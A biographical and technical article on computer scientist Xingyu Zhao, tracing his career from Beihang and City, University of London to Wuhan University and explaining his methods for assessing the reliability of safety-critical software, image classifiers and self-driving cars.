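# Xingyu Zhao: career and work on the reliability of software and AI

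## Career, collaborators and funding

Xingyu Zhao is a computer scientist who works on the reliability of software and artificial intelligence. He studies how often a system will fail in use and how much evidence is needed to support that estimate. In 2026 he joined Wuhan University full-time as Professor in Safe AI in the School of Cyber Science and Engineering. He moved from the University of Warwick in England, where he is now an honorary associate professor. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) lists Wuhan as his first affiliation and Warwick as his second, so older pages that present him as Warwick staff are out of date.

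Zhao has studied software that shuts down a nuclear plant, robots that inspect offshore equipment, self-driving cars and chatbots. These systems have little in common as engineering, but for each one somebody has to decide whether the evidence supports a claim that it will rarely fail. Most of Zhao's methods are for helping people make that decision without fooling themselves.

### Beijing and London

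Zhao earned his bachelor's and master's degrees at Beihang University in Beijing. In 2012 he published a paper on how to assess confidence in an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system satisfies a stated claim, such as meeting a safety target.

He then went to the Centre for Software Reliability at City, University of London, for a doctorate supervised by Bev Littlewood and Robin Bloomfield, and submitted his thesis in November 2016. In the thesis, *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, Zhao (2016) thanks three further advisers, Lorenzo Strigini, Andrey Povyakalo and David Wright, and records who contributed what. The group was already working on his subject, software that may never fail. One chapter extends earlier work by Littlewood, Povyakalo and John Rushby. Another extends rules that Littlewood and Wright published in 1997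 for deciding when to stop testing safety-critical software. Littlewood had the first idea behind a third chapter. Strigini and Povyakalo had already noticed that "quasi-perfection", a chance of failure so small that it hardly matters, was a useful concept, and Povyakalo was the first to prove one of the models based on it.

Peter Bishop wrote a 2011 paper with Bloomfield, Littlewood, Povyakalo and Wright on conservative claims about dependability, which Zhao was still citing in 2026. There is no sign that Bishop advised Zhao's doctorate.

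Zhao learned an approach from this group that he uses in most of his later work. When there is little evidence, he reports the worst result consistent with what the assessor actually believes. His university biographies list no post between his thesis and his next job, which began in 2018. That year he also published a journal article on the thesis topic with Littlewood, Povyakalo, Strigini and Wright.

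### Edinburgh, Liverpool and Coventry

Zhao was a research associate at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh from about May 2018 to January 2021. His papers confirm the post, but the months are less certain. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) places him in the university's Smart System Group with Valentin Robu and David Flynn.

At Heriot-Watt, Zhao worked with people who look after physical equipment. The University of Liverpool's *Research outputs* page for him includes papers from 2019, written with Flynn and others, on subsea power cables, wind turbines, drones and the batteries of autonomous robots. It also includes his first work on probabilistic model checking, a technique that uses a mathematical model of a system to compute the probability that the system meets a requirement. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous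 Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) acknowledges partial support from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public funder, through the Offshore Robotics for Certification of Assets (ORCA) Hub. This acknowledgement does not establish that Zhao held a position in the hub.

Zhao continued to work with colleagues at City. Strigini and Kizito Salako, both at the Centre for Software Reliability, co-wrote the 2019 and 2020 papers on vehicles with him. In 2023 and 2024, Salako and Zhao published work on how dependence between tests affects the reliability claims based on them.

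Zhao was a lecturer in computer science at the University of Liverpool from January 2021 to June 2023. He also lists a programme fellowship at the Assuring Autonomy International Programme, at the University of York, on his old homepage.

Zhao's main collaborator at the University of Liverpool was Xiaowei Huang, a professor who leads its Trustworthy Autonomous Cyber Physical System Lab. Huang's group combines machine learning, robotics and formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving things about programs. It verifies and tests neural networks, explains their decisions, and builds safety arguments for machines such as underwater vehicles and self-driving cars. Zhao's expertise in using observed failures to support claims about future use complemented the group's expertise in finding inputs on which a neural network goes wrong. Their joint work includes a 2021 model for assessing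 the reliability of image classifiers, a Bayesian method for explaining a classifier's individual decisions, and an established industrial hazard analysis adapted for systems that learn.

Zhao and Huang worked together before Zhao took the Liverpool job and have continued to do so since Zhao left it. Huang co-wrote Zhao's 2020 framework for critical systems that use neural networks, when Zhao was still in Edinburgh, and the two also co-wrote a 2026 survey of image-generating models.

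In June 2023, Zhao moved to WMG, an engineering department at the University of Warwick in Coventry, where he worked in the Safe Autonomy group. Siddartha Khastgir heads the group, according to the university's *Safe Autonomy* staff list, which no longer included Zhao by July 2026. The group specialises in the testing and approval of automated vehicles and maintains a database of more than 250,000 driving scenarios. Its work closest to Zhao's interests, described on the university's *Safe AI* page, involves checking and improving the robustness of AI models, explaining their decisions, assessing their reliability, and building structured safety justifications for systems that learn.

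A scenario database complements reliability statistics by describing what a car might meet on the road. Zhao insists that a claim about how often the car will fail must also account for how often it will meet each situation. He and Khastgir have worked on ways to describe and vary driving scenarios, the robustness of image generators, and hazard analysis with the help of ChatGPT. Khastgir also co-wrote *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025), for which Zhao was the corresponding author. Another co-author, Peter Popov, works at the Centre for Software Reliability, where Zhao finished his doctorate nine years earlier.

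### Grants, awards and editorial work

Zhao states on his Wuhan University profile that he has helped win £7.8 million in research funding as principal or co-principal investigator. He names EPSRC, the European Union's Horizon programme and the British Academy among the funders of projects he has led, and Siemens, Huawei, NVIDIA, DENSO, Wayve and NCC Group among the industrial partners. The self-reported total includes projects he shared with others, so it is a poor guide to how much money he personally directed. The two grants below, whose values are public, total about £560,000.

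The smaller grant is for SPACE, an Innovate UK project on decentralised machine learning. The University of Liverpool lists it among Zhao's grants, running from October 2022 to March 2024. On another of the university's pages, his colleague Yi Dong says the project is worth £60,000 and aims to balance privacy, accuracy, communication and efficiency when many machines learn together.

The larger grant is an EPSRC New Investigator Award of January 2025, "Harnessing Synthetic Data Fidelity for Assured Perception of Autonomous Vehicles". The University of Warwick's *Projects and initiatives* page gives its value as £500,000 and lists as partners DENSO, Siemens, Wayve, the safety consultancy Adelard and three universities, including City and Liverpool. Engineers test a self-driving car's perception system partly on artificial images, because simulation is cheaper and safer than road testing, but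 they have no standard way to measure how faithful those images are. The usual criterion is realism, which is the wrong one if an image that looks realistic to a person makes the car's neural network behave differently than the real scene would.

The project therefore aims to define fidelity by how the network responds, and to train predictors that score each artificial image against its real counterpart. Testers can use the scores to focus on high-fidelity images when looking for faults, and to work out how imperfect fidelity weakens a reliability estimate. The last step is to produce templates for assurance cases, which manufacturers can use to present this evidence to regulators.

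The University of Warwick advertised for a researcher on the project in January 2025 and listed Zhao, then an assistant professor, as the contact. The post runs to the end of August 2027, well after his departure for Wuhan.

Zhao's role in AIGGREGATE is unclear. It is a €5 million Horizon project on collective decision-making by connected vehicles, with about €500,000 for WMG. The Safe Autonomy group lists it as one of its projects, but Warwick does not name a leader for it. Zhao's profile mentions Horizon funding, which may or may not refer to this project.

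Zhao lists a Best Paper Award at the AISafety 2021 workshop, where his paper on classifiers appeared, and a best-paper nomination at the 2019 International Symposium on Software Reliability Engineering, where he presented his work on road testing. He also lists a nomination at PRICAI 2025, an AI conference, and a modelling award in a British-American competition on privacy technology. He was also selected for China's National High-Level Young Talent Program (Overseas).

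Zhao is an associate editor of *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks and Learning Systems* and sits on the editorial board of *Nature Communications AI & Computing*. He has served as an area chair for NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, and reviews grants for UK Research and Innovation. He says he has written more than 70 papers. Automatically generated lists of his papers can include other people's work. Liverpool's list has a 2025 article on the structural optimisation of materials that is probably by someone else with the same name.

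### How to put a number on failure

Software reliability is the probability that software runs without failure for a stated period or number of tasks, under stated conditions. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues take essentially this definition from the American National Standards Institute. The conditions are part of the definition because software does not wear out. If a program has a fault, the same input in the same state will trigger it every time. The uncertainty is about which inputs will come and which of them the program handles wrongly.

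Some systems act only on request. A protection system in a nuclear plant sits idle until something goes wrong, and then it must shut the plant down. The usual measure for such systems is the probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that the system fails on one randomly chosen request for its service. "Randomly chosen" means chosen according to the operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs or tasks that the system meets in actual use. In symbols,

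pfd = Σ P(x) · F(x),

where the sum runs over all possible demands x, P(x) is the probability that the next demand is x, and F(x) is 1 if the program fails on x and 0 if it does not. For a car or anything else that runs continuously, engineers use a rate of failure per hour or per mile instead.

Suppose two plants install the same shutdown program, which always fails on one rare combination of faults and handles every other demand correctly. That combination makes up 1 in 1,000 demands at the first plant and 1 in 100 at the second, so the program's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is 0.001 at the first and 0.01 at the second. The chance of getting through the next 100 demands without a failure is about 90% (0.999^100) at the first plant and about 37% (0.99^100) at the second.

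This is also why counting bugs is a bad way to measure reliability. Zhao cites a 1984 study by Edward Adams of nine large IBM products, in which about a third of the faults would each show up roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, a tenth as many as removing one fault that shows up every five years.

In practice nobody knows the pfd, so an assessor has to infer it from tests. In the Bayesian approach, she starts with a prior belief, which is a probability distribution over the possible values, and uses Bayes' theorem to update it to a posterior belief after the tests. Suppose an assessor at a third plant thinks the pfd is either 0.001 or 0.01, with a 50% chance of each, and then sees the program handle 300 test demands without a failure. A program with a pfd of 0.001 would do that about 74% of the time, and one with a pfd of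 0.01 only about 5% of the time. Her probability that the pfd is 0.001 therefore rises from 50% to 0.74 / (0.74 + 0.05), or about 94%.

A classical statistician would start with no prior. He would say that if the pfd were 0.01 or worse, 300 clean demands in a row would happen less than 5% of the time, so he has 95% confidence that the pfd is below 0.01. His 95% describes how rarely a bad program would produce such a test record, whereas the assessor's 94% is the probability that this program is a good one. Zhao and colleagues stress the difference but accept that people make decisions on either kind of confidence.

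Neither number would be enough for a regulator. An assurance case would also need arguments that the test demands matched the plant's operational profile, that each test was independent of the last, that whoever judged the results could recognise a failure, and that the version tested is the one in the plant. If the assessor relies on her 94%, the case would also need to justify her prior, which is often the weakest point. If she had started with only 10% belief in the better value, the same 300 failure-free demands would have raised it to about 63%. A real assessor also has to spread her belief over every possible pfd, not just two convenient values. She usually has no good grounds for the exact shape of that distribution, yet it can decide the answer when tests show few failures or none. Conservative Bayesian inference, the method Zhao began to develop in his doctorate, needs only the few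 beliefs she can defend and gives the worst result they allow.

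## The doctoral thesis: software that may never fail

The claimed pfd for the combined control and safety systems of the UK European Pressurised Reactor, a nuclear plant design, is one in a billion. To support that figure with 95% confidence from testing alone, classical statistics would require about three billion demands in a row without a failure. At one demand per second, this would take 95 years. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015) point out in *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* that, long before then, doubts about whether the tests were realistic and the results correctly judged would matter more than the number of failure-free demands.

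Zhao's thesis is about the claim that software will never fail in its operating environment. This is logically stronger than claiming a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of one in a billion, but for simple software it can be easier to argue for, because it rests on different evidence. Bertolino and Strigini discussed a program that compares a sensor reading with a threshold and outputs a single bit. It needs only a few lines of code with very few branches, so developers who check it hard enough have a good chance of getting it right. An engineer who claims a tiny but non-zero pfd seems to admit that the software is too complex for that, and then has to defend a number that few people will believe.

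Nobody can be certain that a program is perfect, so the thesis considers the probability that it is. This probability is useful because it applies to any length of service. If a shutdown system will face 100 demands in its lifetime and its owner wants 99% confidence that it will handle them all without failure, Zhao and colleagues calculate that its probability of failure on demand must be no worse than about 1 in 10,000. For 1,000 demands it must be about 1 in 100,000, and for 10,000 demands about one in a million. An owner with 99% confidence that the software is perfect has 99% confidence for any number of demands, but that confidence is hard to reach.

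### The Littlewood and Rushby bound

The probability of perfection also helps in assessing systems that have a backup. Many plants use two separately built channels, A and B, either of which can shut the plant down, so the system fails only if both channels fail on the same demand. Engineers can multiply the channels' pfds to get the system's pfd only if the channels fail independently. In that case, two channels that each fail once in 1,000 demands make a system that fails once in a million. But some demands are difficult for every developer, and if both channels fail on the same rare demands, the system still fails once in 1,000. Experiments in the 1980s, notably by Knight and Leveson, showed that engineers cannot assume that separately written programs fail independently.

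In 2012 Littlewood and Rushby found a product that is safe to use when channel B is simple enough to be perfect:

system pfd ≤ pfd of A × probability that B is imperfect.

The proof has two cases. If B is perfect, the system never fails. If B is imperfect, assume the worst, that it fails whenever A does. The system then fails only when A fails and B is imperfect. If those two events are independent, the chance of both is the product of their probabilities. If A has a pfd of 1 in 10,000 and there is a 1% chance that B is imperfect, the system's pfd is at most one in a million. To reach one in a billion with the same channel A, an assessor would have to put the chance that B is imperfect at 1 in 100,000. In the thesis, Zhao doubts that anyone can hold a belief that precise.

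The bound holds only if "A fails on this demand" and "B is imperfect" are independent once both probabilities are known. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, defend this condition by imagining two urns. One holds every demand the plant might make, and the other holds every program B's developers might have written. Drawing a faulty program from the second urn doesn't affect which demand comes out of the first. The argument is convincing, although Zhao concedes that no theory or experiment shows the condition to hold universally.

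In practice nobody knows the two probabilities, so the independence no longer holds. If A fails, the assessor may suspect the whole problem is difficult and lose some confidence in B. In 2013 Littlewood and Povyakalo dealt with this by multiplying the two claimed bounds and adding the doubts about them. An assessor who is 95% confident that A's pfd is below 1 in 10,000, and 95% confident that B's probability of imperfection is below 1%, can be at least 90% confident in a system pfd below one in a million.

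These results describe the average system that a development process would produce. Zhao adapted them to one particular pair of channels, with mixed success. In one example, the assessor is 95% confident that A's pfd is below 1 in 100,000 and 99% confident that B is perfect. She can guarantee only that the chance of system failure is at most about 1 in 100, because in the remaining 1% of cases both channels might fail every time. If she is also certain that A's pfd is below 1 in 1,000, the limit falls to about 1 in 100,000. But, as Zhao points out, she could get much the same figure without his theorem by multiplying her 1% doubt about B by the highest pfd she considers possible for A.

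### What failure-free tests can guarantee

The assessor therefore needs a probability that B is perfect, and the obvious evidence is a long run of tests without a failure. In his thesis, Zhao uses conservative Bayesian inference to work out how strongly such a run supports a claim of perfection. Bishop's 2011 paper introduced the approach for claims about pfd, and Zhao applied it to perfection.

The assessor states two beliefs before testing. She gives a probability θ that the program is perfect, so that its pfd is exactly zero, and a probability x that its pfd is above some value y. She says nothing else, so infinitely many prior distributions fit her beliefs. After n tests without a failure, Bayes' theorem gives

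P(perfect | n clean tests) = θ / (θ + S),

where S is the prior probability that the program is imperfect but passes all n tests anyway. The lowest answer comes from the prior that makes S as large as possible.

A program with pfd p passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is largest when p is small. So the worst prior pushes every imperfect program as close to zero as her beliefs allow. The probability x has to stay at y or above, so it all goes to y, where it contributes x(1 − y)ⁿ to S. The remaining 1 − x − θ can go as close to zero as anyone likes without reaching it, and programs there pass practically every test. Adding the pieces gives the lowest confidence consistent with what she said:

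θ* = θ / (1 − x + x(1 − y)ⁿ).

As n grows, the last term approaches zero and θ* rises towards θ / (1 − x). This limit is below 1 unless the assessor has ruled out every pfd between zero and y.

Suppose she gives the program a 50% chance of being perfect and a 1% chance of having a pfd above 0.001. The formula guarantees her 50.3% confidence that it is perfect after 1,000 clean tests, and 50.5% after either 10,000 or 100,000. These results match the figures that Zhao and colleagues print. The guaranteed confidence cannot exceed 0.5 / 0.99, because a perfect program and one with an extremely small pfd pass the same tests. Testing has only convinced her that the pfd is not above 0.001, which she already thought very likely.

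She would have no good reason to rule out a pfd between zero and 0.001. If she could rule it out, 10,000 clean tests would instead raise her confidence that the pfd is zero from 50% to 99.995%.

### Ruling out unreasonable priors

Because the guarantee barely changes after 100,000 tests, the method could be criticised as too cautious to use. This limit applies only to the guarantee, and an assessor who could defend a complete prior might end up far more confident. The remedy in the thesis, which began as Littlewood's idea, is to exclude priors that no reasonable person would hold and then find the worst of those that remain. The assessor must exclude them before she sees the test results, because doing so afterwards in response to a disappointing answer would be cheating.

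Zhao and colleagues first reject priors that put a lump of probability on one particular non-zero pfd. An engineer might well say there is a 50% chance that a program is perfect, but not that there is a 20% chance that its pfd is exactly 0.1234. They also require the prior to treat every pfd as possible. They then use the Beta family, a flexible set of curves between 0 and 1, as an example. In the case above, the worst Beta curve gives only 50.5% confidence after 100,000 tests. When they also reject U-shaped curves, which rise without limit at zero or one, the guaranteed confidence increases to 96.4%.

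This answers the charge only in part. The first round of pruning is easy to defend but barely improves the result. Nearly all the improvement comes from the second round, which limits how much probability can lie very close to zero. Under the worst curve that remains, the assessor believes that an imperfect program has only about a 0.4% chance of having a pfd below one in a million. That is a strong belief about simple, carefully checked software, because its remaining fault may well be as obscure as the rarest ones in Adams's IBM data.

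The choice of Beta curves matters too. The authors accept that a regulator might reject it, and they did not know whether any curve with a single peak would work as well. Not every such curve would, because one with a tall, thin spike right next to zero and a low, flat tail fits both of her stated beliefs but brings the ceiling back to about 50.5%. So the higher figure depends on a belief about very small pfds that the tests cannot check. The pruning at least makes that belief explicit, so a regulator can challenge it.

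### Earlier systems and formal proof

Manufacturers often support claims about a new system by pointing out that similar systems they built never failed. Zhao's thesis and a later article, *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2018), extend a model by Littlewood and Wright to assess how strongly such a record supports these claims. The model treats a development process as a source of programs, some proportion of which are perfect.

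Suppose the assessor sees a 5% chance that this proportion is below 90%. If this is her only belief about it, no number of failure-free systems will reduce her worst-case doubt. Zhao and colleagues then add a second belief, a 10% chance that the proportion is below 99%, and assume for simplicity that every imperfect program has a pfd of 0.001. Ten earlier systems that each passed 10,000 tests now reduce the 5% doubt to about 2.1%. Running a hundred times as many tests on each system makes almost no difference. Having 50 systems instead of ten reduces the doubt to 0.05%, but hardly anyone who builds safety-critical software has that many similar systems to show.

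When Zhao drops the assumption that all imperfect programs are equally bad, a record of past success can increase an assessor's doubt. In one of his examples, ten earlier systems without a single failure raise it from 5% to 5.67%. The record is evidence against processes that produce unreliable programs. Under the worst prior, however, it most favours a process whose programs are all reliable but slightly less often perfect than she had hoped. More detailed beliefs can reverse the effect, and in another example ten systems reduce the doubt to 3.5%. This requires her to set a firm upper limit on the chance that the process produces a reliable but imperfect program. With a looser limit, the doubt rises again. Zhao takes the counterintuitive result as a warning against trusting intuition about track records.

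Formal proof has the advantage of covering every input at once, but it shows only that a program matches its written specification, and the specification can be wrong. In an experiment called Darts, engineers wrote a formal specification for one program. Careful review missed a reversed sign in an equation, and the error was still there when testing began. The software that checks the proof can also contain errors.

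Zhao derives a formula for how far a successful proof should raise confidence that a program is perfect. The main danger is that the program and the specification share a misunderstanding. Suppose, for illustration, that the proof checker never errs and the assessor starts with 50% confidence in perfection. She assigns a 5% chance to the program being perfect but the specification wrongly rejecting it, and a 5% chance to the two sharing a fault. A successful proof raises her confidence to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05), or 90%. If she instead puts the chance of a shared fault at 45%, her confidence stays at 50%. A proof can therefore raise confidence far more than tests can, but only if she has grounds for thinking that a shared fault is unlikely. Zhao admits that assessors would struggle to estimate this chance, and he describes the chapter as speculative and preliminary.

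### Quasi-perfection

Strigini and Povyakalo suggested another way past the ceiling. If testing cannot distinguish a perfect program from one that almost never fails, the assessor can stop trying to distinguish them. She calls a program quasi-perfect if its pfd is no greater than some small number ε, chosen so that the program will probably never fail in its lifetime. For a reactor that expects 100 demands, Zhao and colleagues suggest an ε of about 1 in 10,000. The two-channel bound becomes

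system pfd ≤ ε(1 − q) + (pfd of A) × q,

where q is the probability that B is not quasi-perfect. Setting ε to zero gives back the Littlewood and Rushby bound.

In one example, they set ε at one in a million and channel A's pfd at no more than 1 in 10,000, and base their beliefs about B loosely on the Knight and Leveson experiment. After B passes 100,000 tests, the method based on perfection gives an upper bound of 76 in a million on the system's pfd, and the one based on quasi-perfection gives 74 in a million. After ten million tests, the first bound is unchanged and the second is about one in a million. Both bounds hold with at least 85% confidence.

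The improvement comes only when the number of tests exceeds about 1/ε. As long as A's pfd is above ε, the bound cannot fall below ε. To support a claim of one in a billion, the assessor would have to set ε at one in a billion or less, and would again need billions of tests. Quasi-perfection is better suited to more modest targets.

A reviewer of the 2017 paper raised a more basic objection. The reviewer asked why an assessor who will not commit to a complete prior, perhaps because she could face legal consequences for a mistake, would commit to two or three points on it. Zhao and colleagues replied that specifying a few points is still difficult but much easier than specifying a complete prior. They added that an assessor who cannot manage even this should decline to make the claim, so the method does not help her.

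### Tests that are not independent

The (1 − y)ⁿ in the worst-case formula assumes that tests are independent, but real tests can come in clusters. Suppose a program has a pfd of 0.01, and 1,000 tests fall into 100 groups of ten demands so alike that the program passes all ten or fails all ten. The program has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of passing every test. An assessor who assumed independence would put that chance at about 1 in 23,000 (0.99^1,000), so if every test passed, she would conclude that the program was much more reliable than it is.

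Salako and Zhao's papers of 2023 and 2024 do not assume that tests are independent. Before looking for the worst case, the assessor also states how strongly she doubts their independence. Salako and Zhao applied the method to a nuclear protection system and found that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic. They also found that an assessor who starts with too little confidence can eventually become less confident as failure-free tests accumulate, because software with a high pfd can also pass many tests in a row when the tests resemble one another.

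## Machine learning in robots and self-driving vehicles

Nobody can plausibly claim that an image classifier will never fail, because a neural network learns from examples, no specification can cover every possible picture, and a tiny change to a picture can change the network's answer. For this kind of software, Zhao and his colleagues went back to estimating how often it fails rather than asking whether it is perfect.

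Their fullest attempt, *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021), began as a preprint, which they revised in 2022. It extends the classifier model that Zhao had presented at the AISafety workshop. Zhao is one of its nine authors.

### From a safety target to a classifier

A wrong label causes harm only when a machine acts on it, so the analysis starts with the whole machine. The analysts first list what the machine must not do, such as come too close to an oil pipe. Then, in a hazard and operability study, experts consider what would happen if each flow of data were missing, late or wrong. Dong and colleagues trace a wrong value from an underwater robot's object detector to erratic navigation, collision or a failed inspection.

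The analysts then build a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of component failures that lead to an accident. If they know the tolerable accident risk, they can work down the tree to a limit on each component's failure rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot's owner tolerates a collision in 1 of every 10,000 encounters with a pipe. The robot collides only if the classifier mislabels the pipe and a backup sonar misses it, and the sonar misses 1 pipe in 100. If the two fail independently, the classifier may mislabel up to 1 image in 100. The assessor has to justify assuming independence, as with the two shutdown channels in Zhao's thesis.

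This limit applies to the probability of misclassification per input (pmi), the chance that a classifier mislabels one input drawn from its operational profile. It is the classifier's equivalent of a probability of failure on demand (pfd). Dong and colleagues count only mistakes that matter for safety. They count each object once, when it first comes into view, because successive video frames are too alike to be independent tests.

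The hardest number to find is the target at the top of the fault tree. The authors knew of no accepted standard for machines that learn, and suggest using average human performance. For underwater inspection, that would mean the accident record of divers and remote operators, but there is little data on it. Without a numerical target, their case study has no requirement against which to judge the estimated pmi.

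### Four steps to an estimate

The simplest way to estimate pmi is to test the classifier on typical images and count its mistakes. Dong and colleagues consider this insufficient, because a classifier can label a test image correctly and mislabel an almost identical one. They therefore also test images close to each test image, in four steps.

1. They divide the space of possible inputs into small cells. In the real image datasets that Yang and colleagues studied in 2020, images with different correct labels were always at least a certain distance apart. If the cells are small enough, everything in a cell should have the same correct label.
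2. They estimate the operational profile over these cells. The method, kernel density estimation, replaces each collected data point with a small bump and adds up the bumps.
3. They sample random inputs within a cell and count how many the network mislabels. The remaining share measures probabilistic robustness, the proportion of small, meaning-preserving changes to an input under which a model still answers correctly. The answers have to be correct as well as stable, since a network that answers "dog" every time is perfectly stable and useless.
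4. They weight each cell's error rate by how often inputs fall there, and add the results.

In symbols,

pmi = Σ OPᵢ · λᵢ,

where OPᵢ is the chance that the next input falls in cell i and λᵢ is the share of inputs in that cell that the network mislabels. The authors also combine the uncertainties in these estimates into an upper confidence bound.

In an invented example with two regions, an underwater robot takes 90% of its pictures in clear water, where the network mislabels 0.1% of them, and 10% in murky water, where it mislabels 5%. Its pmi is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.0059, which is within the limit of 1 in 100 from the collision example. At a site where half the pictures are taken in murky water, the same network has a pmi of 0.0255, which exceeds the limit.

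In the model's first demonstration, a network classifies points in a square, which the authors divide into 62,500 cells. They estimate a pmi of 0.0049, with a 97.5% upper bound that is almost the same. Yet the network mislabelled 1.8% of the test points, nearly four times that bound, and the bound does not account for this gap. If the data represent the operational profile, as the authors assume, the test error also estimates pmi, so the two figures should roughly agree.

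Dong and colleagues attribute the difference to the network's robustness. Another likely cause is that, in cells with no data, they take the network's own majority answer as the correct label, so a cell in which the network is consistently wrong looks almost perfect. The results on two further datasets fit this explanation, with a much larger gap between test error and estimated pmi where data are sparse (8.0% and 0.8%) than where they are dense (0.79% and 0.52%). They acknowledge that the majority vote is a strong assumption if the network has regions where it performs very badly.

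### Underwater and on the ground

Real images create a much bigger problem, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of values in an input. Each image in the underwater study has 196,608 values. The researchers train a second network to compress an image to eight values, estimate the operational profile in that smaller space, and test the area around each image in a random sample. This makes the calculation feasible, but they have to assume that errors in the profile and in the local tests are negligible compared with the sampling error.

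The underwater vehicle was a simulated BlueROV2 in a simulated wave tank. It had to follow a route, recognise six objects, keep a safe distance from them and dock. The objects included a pipe, an oil barrel and the vehicle's docking cage. The ground vehicle was a physical robot called Jackal, which had to recognise five kinds of traffic sign. Both vehicles used YOLOv3, an object detector from 2018, so the results are for an old generation of networks.

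For each vehicle, the authors compared normal training with adversarial training, in which the network learns from images that an algorithm has altered to mislead it. They also measured mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 for how well a network finds and labels objects. On the underwater test images, adversarial training reduced this score from 0.917 to 0.854, but it also reduced the estimated pmi. On the traffic signs, the score fell from 0.988 to 0.801, and for one-way signs from 0.990 to 0.520. Dong and colleagues warn, based on the ground-vehicle result, that adversarial training can make a classifier less reliable overall if it lowers ordinary accuracy too much.

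Neither study compares the estimated pmi with how often the vehicle mislabelled objects on later missions, which would be the most convincing check. The authors did check their estimate for a medical model with only 11 inputs, which predicts how severe COVID-19 will be in cancer patients. Their estimate agreed with one from 100,000 simple random samples. That supports their sampling method, but the assumptions about images remain untested.

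In the assurance case, each of the four steps becomes a claim, and each assumption becomes a further claim that the developer has to defend. Some assumptions will be hard to defend. For example, developers often collect equal numbers of each kind of object for training, so the dataset does not match actual use. The authors also assume that all small changes within a cell are equally likely, and that the estimates for different cells are independent, which they admit is hard to justify. In the two-region example, if the share of murky pictures is somewhere between 5% and 15%, the pmi is somewhere between 0.0035 and 0.0084. The safety argument is incomplete because it covers only classification. An object detector must also locate objects, detect them in time and track them.

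### Probabilistic robustness since then

Stefan Webb and colleagues introduced probabilistic robustness in 2018, and Dong and colleagues used their sampling method. Zhao has since made probabilistic robustness one of his main subjects. The University of Liverpool's list of his papers includes a benchmark of training methods and a conservative version of the measure, both from 2025, and an introductory guide from 2026.

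His recent work also tries to improve robustness as well as measure it. Standard adversarial training searches for the most damaging small change to each image and trains the network on the result. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, also generate damaging changes, but they give the most extreme ones less weight. They derive the weights from a lower bound on probabilistic robustness, which simplifies to

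chance of a wrong label ≤ average loss / smallest loss on any mislabelled input.

The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. When the network mislabels an image, that probability is at most 50%, so the loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. If the average loss over small random changes to an image is 0.07, the network mislabels at most about 10% of the changed images. Reducing the average loss therefore lowers this guaranteed maximum.

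Zhang and colleagues report that their method consistently improves probabilistic robustness, and that their weights also help standard adversarial training. Algebraically, however, with enough samples the weights exactly cancel the preference for damaging changes, and the method becomes equivalent to training on random ones. Any advantage over this simpler random training must therefore come from how the method behaves with the limited samples used in practice.

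Researchers at City have examined a different weakness in classifier assessment, the lack of detail in failure records. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that either allows a self-driving car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can fail by missing a danger or by intervening unnecessarily, but a log may not record which type of failure occurred. Using an extension of conservative Bayesian inference, they show that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. Better records are hard to get because, if the car brakes and nothing happens, someone has to reconstruct what would have happened had it not braked.

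### What road testing can show

For a complete vehicle, an assessor can count crashes or deaths per mile. A widely cited RAND Corporation study used classical statistics to calculate that a manufacturer's vehicles would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to support a claim of fewer than one death per 100 million miles with 95% confidence.

In their 2020 study, Zhao and colleagues added what the developers know before road testing begins. For example, a car may have a simple safety system that stops it, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. The assessor states how confident she is that the car already meets a strict engineering goal, and gives a lowest possible failure rate, since even perfect software cannot prevent a burst tyre. Unlike earlier versions of conservative Bayesian inference, which handled only failure-free tests, this one allows for occasional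 failures.

The reduction in required miles depends heavily on her initial confidence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that she wants to make the same claim and is already 90% confident that the true rate is no more than one death per 10 billion miles. The study's theorem then requires about 75 million miles without a death. If she starts with 50% confidence, she needs about 300 million, so her prior knowledge doesn't reduce the requirement at all.

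In the 90% case, a single death would raise the requirement from 75 million miles to about 1.7 billion if the lowest possible rate is 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile, the paper's illustrative value. The worst prior puts all the good cars at that lowest rate, where a death is almost impossible, so one death is strong evidence that this car is not one of them.

Zhao and colleagues accept that some targets will remain impractical to verify. They also say that a fall in how often human drivers have to take over can help a manufacturer plan its testing, but they warn against using it as evidence that the car is safe.

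### Scenarios or miles

Manufacturers prefer to test cars in selected, often dangerous, scenarios rather than wait for those scenarios to occur on the road. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* that this practice has no sound rule for when to stop testing and no way to measure the remaining risk. Covering every category on a list of scenarios does not measure how often the car will crash.

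They propose measuring the probability of failure per scenario, which is the chance that the car fails in a scenario drawn at random from those it will meet in use. "Failure" can mean a crash, a near miss or any other event the assessor chooses. The formula has the same form as the one for pmi, with kinds of scenario in place of cells. Scenario tests can therefore support a reliability estimate only if the assessor knows how common each kind of scenario is and how common the chosen test cases are within it.

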